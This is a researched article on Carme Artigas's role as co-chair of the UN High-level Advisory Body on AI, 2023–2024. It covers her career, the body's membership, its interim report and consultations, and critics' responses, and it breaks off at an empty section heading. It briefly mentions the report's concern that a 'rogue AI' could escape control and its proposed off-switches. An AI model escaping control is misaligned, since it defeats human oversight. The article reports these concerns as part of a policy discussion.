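# Carme Artigas as co-chair of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI

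## How Artigas came to co-chair the advisory body

Carme Artigas is a Spanish technology entrepreneur and former government official. From October 2023 she and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, co-chaired the UN's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence. Secretary-General António Guterres convened the 39-person group for twelve months to recommend how the world should govern AI, but it had no power to make rules. It published an interim report in December 2023 and a final report in September 2024. According to the UN slide deck *Governing AI for Humanity*, world leaders that September approved in principle its proposals for an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance.

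When Artigas became co-chair, she was still a secretary of state in the Spanish government, and Spain was leading the EU governments' side of the talks on the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. She was therefore helping to settle Europe's AI rules in the same weeks that she was co-leading the UN's search for global ones.

### Career before the UN

Artigas came to government from business. She co-founded Synergic Partners, an early European big-data company, in 2006. The Spanish telecoms group Telefónica bought it at the end of 2015, and she stayed on as chief executive until Telefónica finished absorbing it at the end of 2018, according to the CV in Euroamerica's *Carme Artigas* (2021). She then spent about a year advising the boards of international companies.

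In January 2020 Spain's Council of Ministers put Artigas in charge of the new Secretariat of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence, one of two offices the government created to strengthen the digital side of its economy ministry (ESMARTCITY, 2020). UN News reports in *The UN's role in setting international rules on AI* that she introduced a national AI strategy, a national plan for digital skills and a Charter of Digital Rights while in that post. According to her biography in the UN's *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, she also represented Spain at the OECD, at the G20 and among the EU's telecoms ministers.

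Spain held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU in the second half of 2023, when the AI Act was in its last round of negotiations. The presiding country chairs the talks among the member governments and negotiates with the European Parliament on their behalf. Biographies of Artigas differ on how large her own part was. The speaker's note in South Summit's *Carme Artigas* credits her with leading both the negotiations and the approval of the Act. ADIA Lab's *Carme Artigas*, from the Emirati research institute where she is a fellow, credits her with "a crucial role in advancing" it. Speakers often supply such notes themselves, so neither is strong evidence of who did what. "Approval" is also too strong, because the negotiators reached a provisional deal in December 2023 and the EU formally adopted the law only in 2024.

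### The call for nominations and the launch

Guterres proposed an advisory body in 2020, before the public excitement over chatbots, in his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, a programme for the UN's work on technology. In 2023 the UN Secretariat opened a public call for nominations, titled *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, which closed on 31 August. Anyone could nominate an expert, including themselves. The Secretariat wanted people with leading expertise in AI governance or in a field where AI is used, and a mix of regions, genders, ages and disciplines. It would judge nominees on their suitability, capacity and willingness to contribute. Both serving and former officials could apply, so Artigas's government post did not disqualify her.

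The UN's slides list more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries, while its page about the body reports over 2,000 nominations. Both figures can be right if some experts received more than one nomination. Governments could also nominate experts, and none of these documents records who nominated Artigas.

Guterres formally chose the members, but his technology envoy's office did much of the work of selecting them. Henshall (2023), in *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do*, quoted a senior UN official who said that this office had selected the group with input from other UN organisations such as UNESCO. *Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, a project document from the Digital Cooperation Fund, the UN fund that helped pay for the work, adds that the UN human rights office jointly ran the selection and that UN Women was invited to help.

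Guterres launched the body in New York on 26 October 2023. In his remarks, which the UN (2023) published, he complained that AI expertise was concentrated in a handful of companies and countries, and he asked the members for preliminary recommendations in three areas by the end of the year:

- the international governance of AI
- a shared understanding of its risks and challenges
- ways to use AI to speed up the Sustainable Development Goals, the 17 development targets that UN member states set for 2030

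That left about nine weeks. Final recommendations were to follow by summer 2024, according to a UN press release (2023). The schedule was tight because world leaders were to meet at the UN in September 2024 for the Summit of the Future, a conference on reforming international cooperation. Governments intended to agree there on a Global Digital Compact, a common text on digital technology, and Guterres wanted them to have the advisory body's proposals while they were still negotiating it. They adopted the compact on 22 September 2024.

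### The naming of the co-chairs

No co-chairs had been named on launch day. The UN's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), dated 26 October, lists 39 members with their posts and countries, but does not identify Artigas or Manyika as co-chairs. Henshall wrote the same day that the co-chairs would be selected at the first meeting, on 27 October. The UN's slides confirm that the members met online that day.

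The press had named both co-chairs by the following week. The earliest dated report is ETCentric's *Google, Microsoft, Sony Tapped for UN AI Governance Board* (2023), from 31 October. ITWeb's *Google exec Manyika to co-chair UN's AI advisory body* (2023) followed on 1 November. Nover's *The UN takes on AI* (2023), written for the media company of Ian Bremmer, a member of the body, named the pair that same week. They were therefore probably named between 27 and 31 October, and 27 October is the best guess if the meeting went to plan.

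It is less clear who chose the co-chairs. Henshall's account suggests they were chosen at the meeting, though he did not write that the members would vote. ITWeb reported that the UN "has appointed" Manyika, with Artigas as the second co-chair. Both accounts could be true, since Guterres's office could have proposed two names and the members could have accepted them. No known statement from the UN or the Spanish government confirms the day or the procedure.

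There is also no published reason for choosing these two. The pairing does fit the balance the UN wanted, since one is a woman from a European government and the other is a man from an American company, whom the UN lists under Zimbabwe, his country of birth. Artigas had also run a technology business before she regulated the industry, which may have helped her case with members from both government and industry.

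### What the co-chairs had to do

The body's short terms of reference are annexed to both of its reports. The version in the final report, the UN's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), provides for 38 members "as well as a member Secretary", two co-chairs, and an Executive Committee with a seat for every stakeholder group (government, business, civil society and academia). The terms contain nothing else about the leadership, such as duties for the co-chairs or the committee, a voting rule, or a provision on who makes the final decision on a text.

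The co-chairs' duties have to be inferred from what they did. UN News credited Artigas with leading the members in producing the interim report. When Guterres and several members met reporters at Davos in January 2024, Artigas could not attend, and Manyika presented that report on the body's behalf. "Otherwise we'd be doing this together," he told them, according to the UN's transcript, adding that the two had been working very closely. Artigas also sat on the Executive Committee, according to the author note in Project Syndicate's *Carme Artigas*, which accompanies an article of 21 December 2023 and does not mention that she was co-chair. The final report's membership list includes a role that is not in the terms, that of co-rapporteur, which Bremmer and Marietje Schaake of Stanford University both held.

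The co-chairs did not need every member to endorse every point in the final report, which rests on what its preface calls "a majority consensus". Under its terms, the body had to avoid duplicating existing forums and respect current UN structures along with "national, regional, and industry prerogatives". The terms also allowed the second report to include detailed recommendations for a new international agency on AI.

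Artigas had no organisation of her own to run. A small secretariat in the technology envoy's office supported the members, and donors paid for it from outside the regular UN budget. The Digital Cooperation Fund's project document sets a budget of $357,581 for the twelve months from November 2023, including about $255,000 for travel. It also requires the envoy's office to clear all communications about the body's work unless the parties agree otherwise in writing. The clause appears among rules for UN agencies and project staff, so it may not have applied to a co-chair giving an interview.

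All members served in a personal capacity, not as representatives of a government, company or university, and the final report has a disclaimer that its wording implies no endorsement by the members' organisations. Nothing Artigas said as co-chair therefore committed Spain or the EU. The seat also belonged to her rather than to Spain, which soon mattered. The separation was less clean in practice, because employers' interests could still influence members. When reporters raised conflicts of interest before the launch, the UN official whom Henshall quoted answered that "impartiality will come about organically" from bringing varied interests together, but the argument over technology companies' influence continued.

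### The 39 members

Sorting the UN's list of 26 October by each person's main post gives the following count.

| Main post | Members |
|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 15 |
| Governments, parliaments and courts | 9 |
| Civil society groups and foundations | 6 |
| Technology companies | 5 |
| Other (a health provider, a political risk consultancy, an independent author) | 3 |
| United Nations | 1 |

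Some of these classifications are a matter of judgment. Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, for instance, is counted here with the governments because she sat in Saudi Arabia's Shura Council, but she also taught computer science. The five members from technology companies are clear: Manyika of Google, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, Mira Murati of OpenAI, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony and Nazneen Rajani of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models.

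The only UN official on the body is Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology. He is almost certainly the "member Secretary" mentioned in the terms of reference, which would explain why some reports put the membership at 38 and others at 39. His position was unusual because his office helped select the members and housed their secretariat, and he then sat among them as they wrote advice for the Secretary-General he served.

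Counted by UN regional group, 14 members came from Western Europe and allied countries such as the United States, Israel and New Zealand, 11 from Asia and the Pacific, six from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. Gill is listed without a country. The body had 20 women and 19 men.

At Davos, Guterres described the membership as half from the north and half from the south. That is nearly right by the countries on the list. Leaving Gill aside, 18 of the 38 members are listed under countries of the Global South, the UN's usual term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific, if Singapore and the Gulf states are included. But the UN appears to have listed members by nationality rather than workplace, so the list is a better guide to where they came from than to where their institutions were based. The members from Google,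 Microsoft and OpenAI, all American companies, are listed under Zimbabwe, New Zealand and Albania, while none of the three listed under the United States worked for a technology company. At least four of the 18 southern members, including Manyika, had their main post at an American or European institution.

### Departure from the Spanish government

Artigas held both posts for about two months. Spain's Council of Ministers ended her appointment as secretary of state on 27 December 2023, and the Boletín Oficial del Estado, the official gazette, published the decision the next day as *Real Decreto 1223/2023, de 27 de diciembre* (2023). The decree, proposed by José Luis Escrivá, the minister for digital transformation, includes thanks for her services but no reason for her departure. The advisory body had published its interim report on 21 December, according to the date on the UN (2023) press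 release, so she was still in government throughout the work on it.

UN News interviewed her on 28 December, "the final day of her mandate" in the Spanish government. She still had ten months to serve at the UN, where members sat in a personal capacity, so the end of her government job did not affect her seat. Manyika called her "my Co-Chair" at Davos a few weeks later. In August 2024, UN Geneva's *Office of the UNSG's Envoy for Technology Press Conference* (2024), a notice for a briefing on the body's recommendations, listed her as co-chair and former secretary of state. The final report also lists her as co-chair.

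Later biographies are unreliable on the dates of her term. South Summit's note lists her as co-chair in 2023–2024 in one line and in 2023–2025 a few lines later. The UN convened the body for twelve months from 26 October 2023, so her term ran from late October 2023 to October 2024, and any biography that gives an earlier start is wrong.

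## The first two months and the interim report, October to December 2023

The advisory body published its interim report on 21 December 2023, 55 days after it first met. Guterres opened the first meeting, held online on 27 October, and asked the members for ambitious recommendations, according to Digital Watch's *Secretary-General António Guterres opened meeting of AI Advisory Body*. The members worked in small groups through November and met in person in New York on 7 and 8 December, which left 13 days to finish the text. Schaake told reporters in January that they had had "six weeks or so" of meetings, which matches the time from the first meeting to the end of the New York one.

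### Working groups and meetings

The members split into five working groups, which the UN's interim report lists in an annex:

- opportunities and enablers
- risks and challenges
- interoperability, meaning ways to make different countries' AI rules and standards work together
- alignment with norms and values
- international institutions

Ten themes cut across the groups, including gender, the future of work, open-source software and human rights. The members left another eight subjects, such as health, finance and national security, for the 2024 "deep dives", in which they questioned invited experts.

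Sources disagree on how many meetings this took. At Davos, Manyika said there were 400 "by one count" in just over two months, while the UN's slides list "40+ working group meetings" in the 2023 part of their timeline. Four hundred meetings in 55 days would be more than seven a day, including weekends, which is plausible only if someone counted every subgroup call and drafting session. Manyika may also have misspoken, since the figures differ by a factor of ten, but he did not correct a reporter who repeated the 400 back to him. The slides' figure is safer for formal meetings.

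The interim report was mostly the members' own work. Manyika said they had consulted other parts of the UN and people outside it, but "not extensively", and Guterres said he had interacted with the group only twice. The members invited comments on the report until 31 March 2024.

### Functions before institutions

Much of the public debate in 2023 was about which existing organisation to copy. Candidates included the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes. The members reviewed eleven such bodies and found lessons in several, but concluded that none would fit AI unchanged, because AI has too many uses and affects too many kinds of people.

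The advisory body first settled what international governance of AI would have to do, and left the choice of institutions to the final report. It called this approach "form follows function". To find out what was missing, it surveyed research on AI governance and compared nine existing initiatives, including the EU's AI Act, China's rules for AI services and the G7's Hiroshima process.

The interim report has five guiding principles for any new institutions:

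1. Govern AI inclusively, by and for the benefit of all.
2. Govern it in the public interest.
3. Build AI governance in step with data governance and shared pools of data.
4. Make governance universal, networked and multi-stakeholder, with business, researchers and civil society taking part alongside states.
5. Anchor it in the UN Charter, human rights law and the Sustainable Development Goals.

It also has seven functions, which the members broke down into 15 tasks, with a rough time for setting up each one. Matching the tasks to the functions gives this timetable.

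| Function | Time to set up |
|---|---|
| Assess regularly where AI is heading | 6–12 months |
| Make national and regional rules work together under a global framework | 6–24 months |
| Harmonise standards, safety and risk management | 12–24 months |
| Help countries develop and use AI for economic and social benefit | 12–24 months |
| Share talent, computing power and data across borders | 12–24 months |
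| Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses | 36 months |
| Hold actors to account under agreed norms | 24–36 months |

This scheme puts research first and enforcement last. The members were also cautious about binding rules. Under the public-interest principle they wrote that states needed to enforce binding norms, but under the seventh function they wrote only that they could not rule out a need for such norms at the global level. Those positions are compatible if most binding rules are national, but the members did not say this explicitly.

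### What the members disagreed about

When a Financial Times reporter at Davos asked what the members had argued over, Manyika first mentioned a difference between regions. According to the UN's transcript, he said many members from the Global South were optimistic about AI but concerned about not being involved in it. He did not describe the northern members' view, though the contrast implies that they worried more about the technology itself.

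Members also argued early on over whether to concentrate on present problems or long-term risks, though Manyika said the argument did not last long. The report reads like a compromise on this point, since its main list of risks is arranged by who or what is vulnerable (individuals, groups, the economy and so on) and so avoids ranking present harms against future ones.

The members also disagreed about how soon to name an institution. Schaake said that some of them wanted to "put a marker down now" because otherwise nobody would care about the report. She was on the winning side, which had argued for modesty, because she thought it inappropriate to announce after six weeks that they knew how to govern AI globally.

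Members gave these accounts while presenting their own report to the press with Guterres beside them, so they had reason to play down any quarrels. Kitano of Sony described the process as learning rather than disagreement. No written dissent by a member is known, although the report's "majority consensus" wording allowed for one.

### How Artigas explained the purpose

Artigas made her case for the body twice that December. On the day the report was released, she co-signed an article for the commentary service Project Syndicate with Manyika, Bremmer and Schaake, all members of the Executive Committee. A week later she gave her interview to UN News.

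Making the case for the UN, Artigas told UN News that until then only a handful of firms and states had discussed how to regulate AI, "all of them in the Global North". Bremmer, Artigas and colleagues likewise wrote in *What Global AI Governance Must Do* that the majority of the world, particularly the Global South, had been absent from the talks, and that only the UN had the legitimacy to bring everyone in. In the interim report, the members wrote more cautiously that many communities had been "largely missing", and they named the G20 and UNESCO among the forums already working on AI. Both have members from the Global South, so Artigas's "all" went too far, although her broader point about unequal influence stands.

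Artigas claimed a larger role for the UN than Guterres did. In the UN's press release, she said the organisation had "a leading role to play". At Davos, Guterres said the UN was not asking to lead a global system, and that it had "no power and no money", only legitimacy and the ability to bring people together.

UN News asked her how such a varied group had reached agreement. She called it a challenge, then mostly described what the members agreed on. They concluded that a global consensus was needed in addition to existing efforts such as the G7's process and the UK's AI Safety Summit. They all wanted to avoid a global divide in access to AI and to protect human rights without hampering innovation. She also said that human intelligence had so far achieved only 16 per cent of the Sustainable Development Goals and that AI might do better. The Davos transcript is a better source on how the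 members settled their differences.

The article's five principles differ somewhat from the report's. They put more weight on privacy and personal agency, leave out the shared pools of data, and begin with adapting solutions to local risks. The article describes its recommendations as "a floor, not a ceiling" and invites readers to propose others.

### A pause and the existential risk

UN News also asked Artigas whether the experts who had called for a pause or even a halt in AI research were right. "I think it's a little bit naive to ask for a pause in innovation," she said. She wanted research to go faster so that people could solve the problems AI was causing.

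She then turned to existential risk, a term that usually means a threat to humanity's survival. She saw the danger as "we all become mad" because nobody could believe what they saw, heard or read, rather than as robots killing everyone. Earlier in the interview, she had described a confusing world in which people cannot tell a machine's writing from a person's. As part of the remedy, she wanted serious news organisations to verify what they publish. Although she objected to slowing research, she did not object to regulation and wanted limits on how people use AI.

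The best-known call for a pause was narrower than the question suggested. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories argued that developers were racing to build systems that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control. They wanted laboratories and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, with independent auditors checking compliance, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop.

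Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) responds to the charge that the proposal was naive. It says that the letter did not ask for a halt to all AI research and that only a few companies could train the models the letter covered. Those companies might welcome a pause but feel unable to stop alone while competitors carried on. It also cites genetic engineering, where scientists halted some experiments in the 1970s and agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference in 1975, after which the field made great progress.

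Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the institute, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences both signed the letter and later sat on the advisory body. Artigas was therefore calling naive a position that at least two of her 39 members had publicly taken. Chace, in *Jann Tallinn on the London Futurists Podcast*, reports that Tallinn favoured a longer pause than the letter asked for, perhaps an indefinite one, because he feared that developers would soon train a model they could not control. Tallinn called the competition between laboratories a "suicide race".

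Artigas and the signatories had more in common than her answer suggests. The letter's first question is whether machines should be allowed to flood information channels with propaganda and untruth, which is close to her own fear, and it also calls for more research on making AI safe. They disagreed about whether that research could catch up while companies kept building stronger systems, and Artigas gave no reason to think it could. She also didn't argue that some companies or countries would ignore a pause, which is probably the best argument against one.

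Artigas's view of existential risk also differed from the body's. In the interim report, the members recorded concern that uncontrollable AI could threaten humanity's existence, while noting the debate over how to assess such threats. They also wrote that they could not rule out a "rogue AI escaping control" and listed "off-switches" among the emergency measures to develop within three years.

By late 2026, campaigners for slowing AI had gone well beyond calling for a six-month pause. More than 134,000 people had signed a later Future of Life Institute statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

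### Criticism of the interim report

Critics disagreed about whether the report was too timid or too ambitious. In *If you want to help humanity, don't fall for “AI” hype* (2024), AlgorithmWatch, a human rights group in Berlin and Zurich, called the seven functions "shockingly under-ambitious" because six of them relied on observation, voluntary rules or self-regulation. The group accepted that a binding global treaty was not feasible, but wanted the body to study existing binding laws and show other countries how to adapt them. The complaint was fair, because Artigas had just helped negotiate the AI Act.

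The US government thought any proposal for new panels, funds or partnerships was premature, and preferred to strengthen existing UN agencies. It particularly doubted the idea of an IPCC for AI. It argued that climate scientists had shared a good deal of evidence before the IPCC began, whereas AI researchers disagreed even about what counts as evidence, so a panel's findings would reflect its members' intuitions.

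The final report satisfied neither the American critics nor AlgorithmWatch. According to the UN's slides, its seven recommendations include a scientific panel and a global fund, despite the American objections, but no treaty or enforcement body. Governments would share reports of serious AI incidents voluntarily. The proposed policy dialogue, where countries would exchange good practice, was at most a partial answer to AlgorithmWatch.

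Others wanted to know what the new institutions would look like. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, noted that the members had not addressed how closely the institutions should be linked. The Association for Progressive Communications, a network of civil society groups, feared another layer of bureaucracy when existing UN bodies already lacked money and political support. The final report responded to these concerns by proposing a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat to coordinate the other institutions. The association had also asked for a threshold beyond which risky development should stop, but the report's seven recommendations contain nothing similar.

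The most detailed critique came from David Kaye, a law professor and former UN special rapporteur. In *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, Kaye (2024) praised the members for diagnosing a concentration of power in a few companies and states, but found that their remedies did not follow from that diagnosis. He asked why making rules interoperable would help, since uniform rules mostly suit multinational companies, and why the report did not discuss competition law. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, also asked for competition measures, and for taxation. In the final report, the members proposed spreading computing power and data more widely through the fund and a training network, but none of the seven recommendations would restrain the companies that hold most of these resources.

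In a blog post based on her submission to the UN, Nordås (2024) called the interim report's claim that AI's benefits went mainly to a few premature, because early research had found the largest gains at work among less experienced staff. She also asked what interoperability would mean in practice. The final report is more concrete on this. It proposes an exchange that would keep a register of AI definitions and standards and identify gaps.

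Kaye's sharpest criticism was that the report never mentioned the UN's human rights office, despite the office's work on AI. He was right, and the office also has no role in the slides' summary of the final recommendations, although the policy dialogue there is rooted in human rights. He also complained that AI's environmental impact appeared only late in the report. The report did mention energy and water use near the beginning, but only in a sentence, and none of the seven recommendations is about environmental impact.

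AlgorithmWatch and Kaye disagreed about the passages on risk. AlgorithmWatch objected to "existential threat" rhetoric that, in its view, distracted from present harms, while Kaye credited the members with moving the debate away from science fiction. Kaye's reading fits the text better, since the members gave far more space to discrimination, disinformation and surveillance than to loss of control. In the final report, they proposed that the scientific panel survey AI's risks every year and issue extra reports when new risks emerged.

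## The consultations of 2024 and how she described them

Many critics of the interim report were responding to the advisory body's request for comments. Between January and May 2024 the members took written submissions, spoke at events, questioned invited experts and met in Geneva and Singapore. They also commissioned two surveys, the second in August. Artigas described this work in public several times, mostly by giving totals that do not always match the UN's records.

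### Written submissions

The body received more than 250 written submissions, from over 150 organisations and 100 individuals. According to UN slides, they came from 43 countries. The invitation in eTrade for all's *Interim Report* included an apology that the form was only in English, for lack of time and resources. This was an awkward limit for a group that wanted to hear from the Global South. The invitation also included a warning that all submissions would be public, so outsiders can check what people asked for.

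A commenter on *Have your say on the future of AI regulation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that the UN had extended the March deadline, and the Association for Progressive Communications dated its submission May. Industry groups also used the form. CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and communications companies, filed comments, and two other industry associations, CTA and WITSA, filed jointly. According to the OECD (2024), the advisory body's secretariat also asked for the OECD's input.

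The final report has annexes on the events, the expert sessions and both surveys, but none on the submissions, so there is no official list of who sent them or how the members responded. Fiona Alexander, a former US Commerce Department official, criticized the consultations in *UN Attempts AI Power Grab. The West Is Unhappy*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis. She called them "seemingly perfunctory" and wrote that the body had ignored "most if not all" of the feedback.

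That goes too far. AlgorithmWatch had asked the members to deal with existing harms before "yet unknowable" ones, and the members wrote in the final report that they had focused on near-term risks and opportunities. The Association for Progressive Communications had wanted built-in ways for outsiders to take part, and the proposed policy dialogue would reserve part of each session for companies and civil society. The members may have made these choices without the feedback. But Alexander was judging a draft dated 7 July, and she gave no examples of ignored feedback.

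Global Partners Digital, a civil society group that had worked closely with the members all year, was a better-placed critic. In *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), it complained that the members had moved away from "form follows function" and now put less weight on common norms. If so, the members did change their plans during the consultations, though not in the way the group wanted.

### Events around the world

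An annex to the UN's final report lists 47 "engagements" between 5 January and 29 May. It places 15 in Europe, seven in North America, six in Asia, three in Latin America, and two each in Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and labels the other ten "global". The labels seem to follow the venue, so they don't reliably show who took part. For example, a dialogue between the OECD and the African Union is listed under Europe.

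Still, Africa got less than Manyika had promised. At Davos in January, he said the body would hold a key meeting in Africa, "probably most likely Kenya", according to the UN's transcript. The three full in-person meetings took place in New York, Geneva and Singapore. The annex has two African entries, dated three days apart in March. One is a session with the African Observatory on Responsible AI, and the other is called "Shaping Global Norms".

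Many of the 47 were appearances at events run by others, such as the World Economic Forum or the Mobile World Congress. Others were trips by the technology envoy's office to China and to Brussels and Paris. The annex does not show how much of this was listening and how much was speech-making.

### Deep dives, Geneva and Singapore

The deep dives were probably the best source of specialist knowledge. More than 500 experts took part, according to the final report. Another annex lists 19 sessions on 15 subjects between 29 March and 24 May, including three on peace and security and two each on agriculture and technical standards. Others covered children, health, gender, work, open-source software and faith-based views. Finance, which the members had put on their list in 2023, had no separate session, though the list of events includes one on finance at Wharton, an American business school. The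 annex gives only the subjects and dates of the sessions, so outsiders cannot tell who the experts were or what they advised.

From 11 to 13 March the members met in Geneva, where many UN agencies are based. Artigas described the visit at a press conference there on 27 August, recorded in a rough automatic transcript, the UN's *Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology* (2024). She said they had consulted agencies working on development, human rights, health, intellectual property, technical standards, peace and security, and meteorology. These meetings could show the members what the UN already did and where a new body would interfere with that work, although agencies also have an interest in protecting their own remits. In the final report, the members named the UN human rights office, whose absence from the interim report Kaye had noted, among those that could lend staff to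 a new AI office.

The last in-person meeting was in Singapore on 28 and 29 May. Artigas reported from there by live link to a conference of the ITU, the UN's telecoms agency. ITU's *AI Governance Day* lists her six conclusions:

- give policymakers reliable and timely scientific information
- link existing governance efforts through regular dialogue
- cooperate on standards
- support the Global South to avoid an AI divide
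- pool money, expertise, data and computing power
- set up a coordinating mechanism

Six of the final report's seven recommendations are already recognisable here. The seventh, a framework for AI training data, was in the 7 July draft that Alexander described. The members had therefore settled most of their proposals by the end of May, which limits what either survey could have contributed. The first survey closed three days before the Singapore meeting, and the second opened a month after the July draft.

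### The Risk Global Pulse Check

The technology envoy's office ran the first survey, the Risk Global Pulse Check, from 13 to 25 May at the members' request. It invited experts from its own networks and the members', including deep-dive participants, then added others whom the first respondents or regional contacts suggested. On a scale from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned), respondents rated their concern that each of 14 kinds of harm from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread in the next 18 months.

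The survey drew 348 responses from people of 68 nationalities. Half came from the UN's Western group, which includes allies such as the United States. Africans made up 19 per cent, people from Asia and the Pacific 18, Latin Americans and people from the Caribbean 9, and Eastern Europeans 4. The Western share was larger by residence, at 57 per cent. The respondents were 191 men, 155 women and two non-binary people.

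Of the respondents, 71 per cent were concerned or very concerned about AI harms, and 89 per cent expected AI adoption to speed up. Damage to information integrity was the highest-rated harm, which fits the fear Artigas had described in December. The two lowest-rated harms were unintended actions by autonomous AI systems and unintended interactions between them. The table gives average ratings for five of the 14 harms.

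| Harm | Western | Non-Western | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity | 4.28 | 4.13 | 4.02 | 4.43 |
| State use of AI in armed conflict | 4.03 | 4.20 | 4.05 | 4.20 |
| Human rights violations | 3.70 | 3.86 | 3.49 | 4.12 |
| Inaccurate AI output in critical fields | 3.53 | 3.88 | 3.50 | 3.97 |
| Unintended autonomous actions | 2.95 | 3.28 | 3.01 | 3.26 |

Three weeks before these results came out, Artigas told reporters in Geneva that perceptions of risk differed between countries and "even" between women and men. She was right about women and men. Women were more worried about all 14 harms, by an average of 0.35 points, compared with an average gap of 0.13 between non-Western and Western respondents. More of the men had technical expertise, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because women were also more worried than men among respondents who train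 or develop AI.

Her claim about countries is harder to check because the annex breaks the results down only by region. Country results would mean little anyway, with about five respondents per country on average. The regions did differ, with average overall concern at 4.26 among Africans, 3.93 in the Western group and 3.79 in Asia and the Pacific.

Artigas also spoke of risks as "the population" sees them, but the survey can't show that because it reached experts whom the UN or its contacts already knew. The annex doesn't give the number invited, so readers can't calculate a response rate. Some respondents had already given their views in the deep dives. Artigas said the body considered short-, medium- and long-term risks, but an 18-month horizon covers only short-term ones. The UN (2024) press release calls the survey the most comprehensive AI horizon-scanning exercise to date. Even if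 that is true, the survey is better evidence of how worries differ within one expert community than of which risks are largest.

### The Opportunity Scan

The second survey, the Opportunity Scan, asked only about AI's benefits. The technology envoy's office invited over 1,000 people between 9 and 21 August, and 121 from 38 countries replied, a response rate of at most 12 per cent. Only the 78 who reported knowledge of poorer countries answered questions about those countries.

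Respondents expected less from AI in development than the UN's language suggested. On a scale where 1 meant no positive impact and 2 a minor one, they rated AI's contribution to science in richer countries at 3.31 and its contribution to reducing inequality there at 1.43. They expected little change within three years. For poorer countries, AI's expected impact was below 2 on 12 of the 14 Sustainable Development Goals in the survey. Artigas nevertheless told an American television interviewer in September that AI was going to be "fundamental" to achieving the goals. She may have been thinking further ahead than three years, but her own body's survey gives that view little support.

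### The published totals

Artigas gave that interview, PBS's *U.N. Report Warns AI May Increase Global Tech Inequality* (2024), the day after the final report came out. By then several counts of the consultations were circulating. At the Geneva press conference, Artigas and Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a member of the body who teaches at a digital university in Senegal, gave different counts.

| Count | Deep dives | Other consultations | People |
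|---|---|---|---|
| Artigas from Singapore, late May | "some 20" | 40+ | 1,000+ |
| Ndiaye in Geneva, 27 August | 16, with 300+ experts | 50+ | – |
| Artigas in Geneva, 27 August | 18 | 75+ meetings, apparently including deep dives | hundreds, "even thousands" |
| Final report, 19 September | 18, with 500+ experts | 40+ | – |
| UN press release, 19 September | 18 | 50+ | 2,000+ |
| Artigas on PBS, 20 September | – | 70+ | 2,000+ |
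| Entries in the annexes | 19 sessions | 47 | – |

The May figures were interim. The figure of 16 deep dives given in August looks like an outdated count, since the last listed session was on 24 May. UN slides from after the September summit still contain both 16 and 18. The official final figure is 18, perhaps because two sessions on the same subject were counted as one.

For the other consultations, "more than 40" is the safest figure because the annex lists 47. The three full meetings bring the total to 50. Artigas's "more than 70" probably also includes the deep dives, which would make the total 69. The survey figures of 340 and 350 are both rounded from 348.

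The total of 2,000 people is the least reliable figure. The slides list it as an estimate, and Artigas had given half that number in late May, when the listed events were almost over. The two surveys added fewer than 500 people, some of whom had already attended a deep dive. The UN may have counted audiences at the events. It described the 2,000 as "participants" or as "experts and stakeholders", but on PBS Artigas called them all experts.

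Artigas had been imprecise about a number before. In May she told the Portuguese news agency Lusa about "more than 50 meetings" with interested parties worldwide. Notícias ao Minuto's *UN advisory board report on AI due by mid-July* presents these meetings as preparation for the interim report, but Manyika had said in January that outside consultation for that report was not extensive. Either Artigas or the reporter probably linked the 2024 meetings to the wrong report.

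### An independent body

In Geneva, Artigas called the advisory body "totally independent" and its recommendations "absolutely scientific based, evidence based". She said she was not representing Spain at all, and by then she had left the Spanish government.

Independence from the UN is more doubtful. The technology envoy's office housed the secretariat and also ran both surveys. The members then recommended a new AI office in the UN Secretariat, which Global Partners Digital expected to grow out of the envoy's office. This does not prove that the staff steered the members, but Artigas did not address the fact that the envoy's office organised much of the evidence and stood to gain from one of the conclusions.

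### Whether governments had a say

Emma Farge of Reuters asked whether the body had consulted states and whether they supported new global rules. Artigas answered that its members had consulted independent experts and shared information with member states at various meetings. She said the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact were a parallel political process.

Artigas understated the role of states, possibly because she was stressing the body's independence in the same answer. The titles in the annex partly support her account, since it lists one "presentation" to member states, in January, and two "updates", in March and April. But Manyika had described the January session as the start of the consultation. About 18 countries spoke at it, and he expected others to send views that the members would "have to incorporate". The members' terms of reference also required them to consult governments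 widely, and in the final report they wrote of "regular consultations with and briefings of Member States".

Some governments also had more chances to be heard than others. The annex lists meetings of the G7 and G20, a presentation to a US government advisory committee and a session with the Latin American and Caribbean states. It lists no session with the UN's African Group, though 48 of the group's 54 countries belonged to none of the seven AI initiatives the members examined.

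Artigas added that the feedback from states had been "very positive", which was too rosy. Alexander reported in July that the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and European governments had objected to a draft of the compact, partly because of its AI proposals. She also wrote that the body's core ideas had appeared in that draft while the members were still debating them. Guterres had always wanted the body's work to feed into the compact, so the overlap is less sinister than Alexander suggested, but Artigas made the two processes sound more separate than they were.

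### Technology companies

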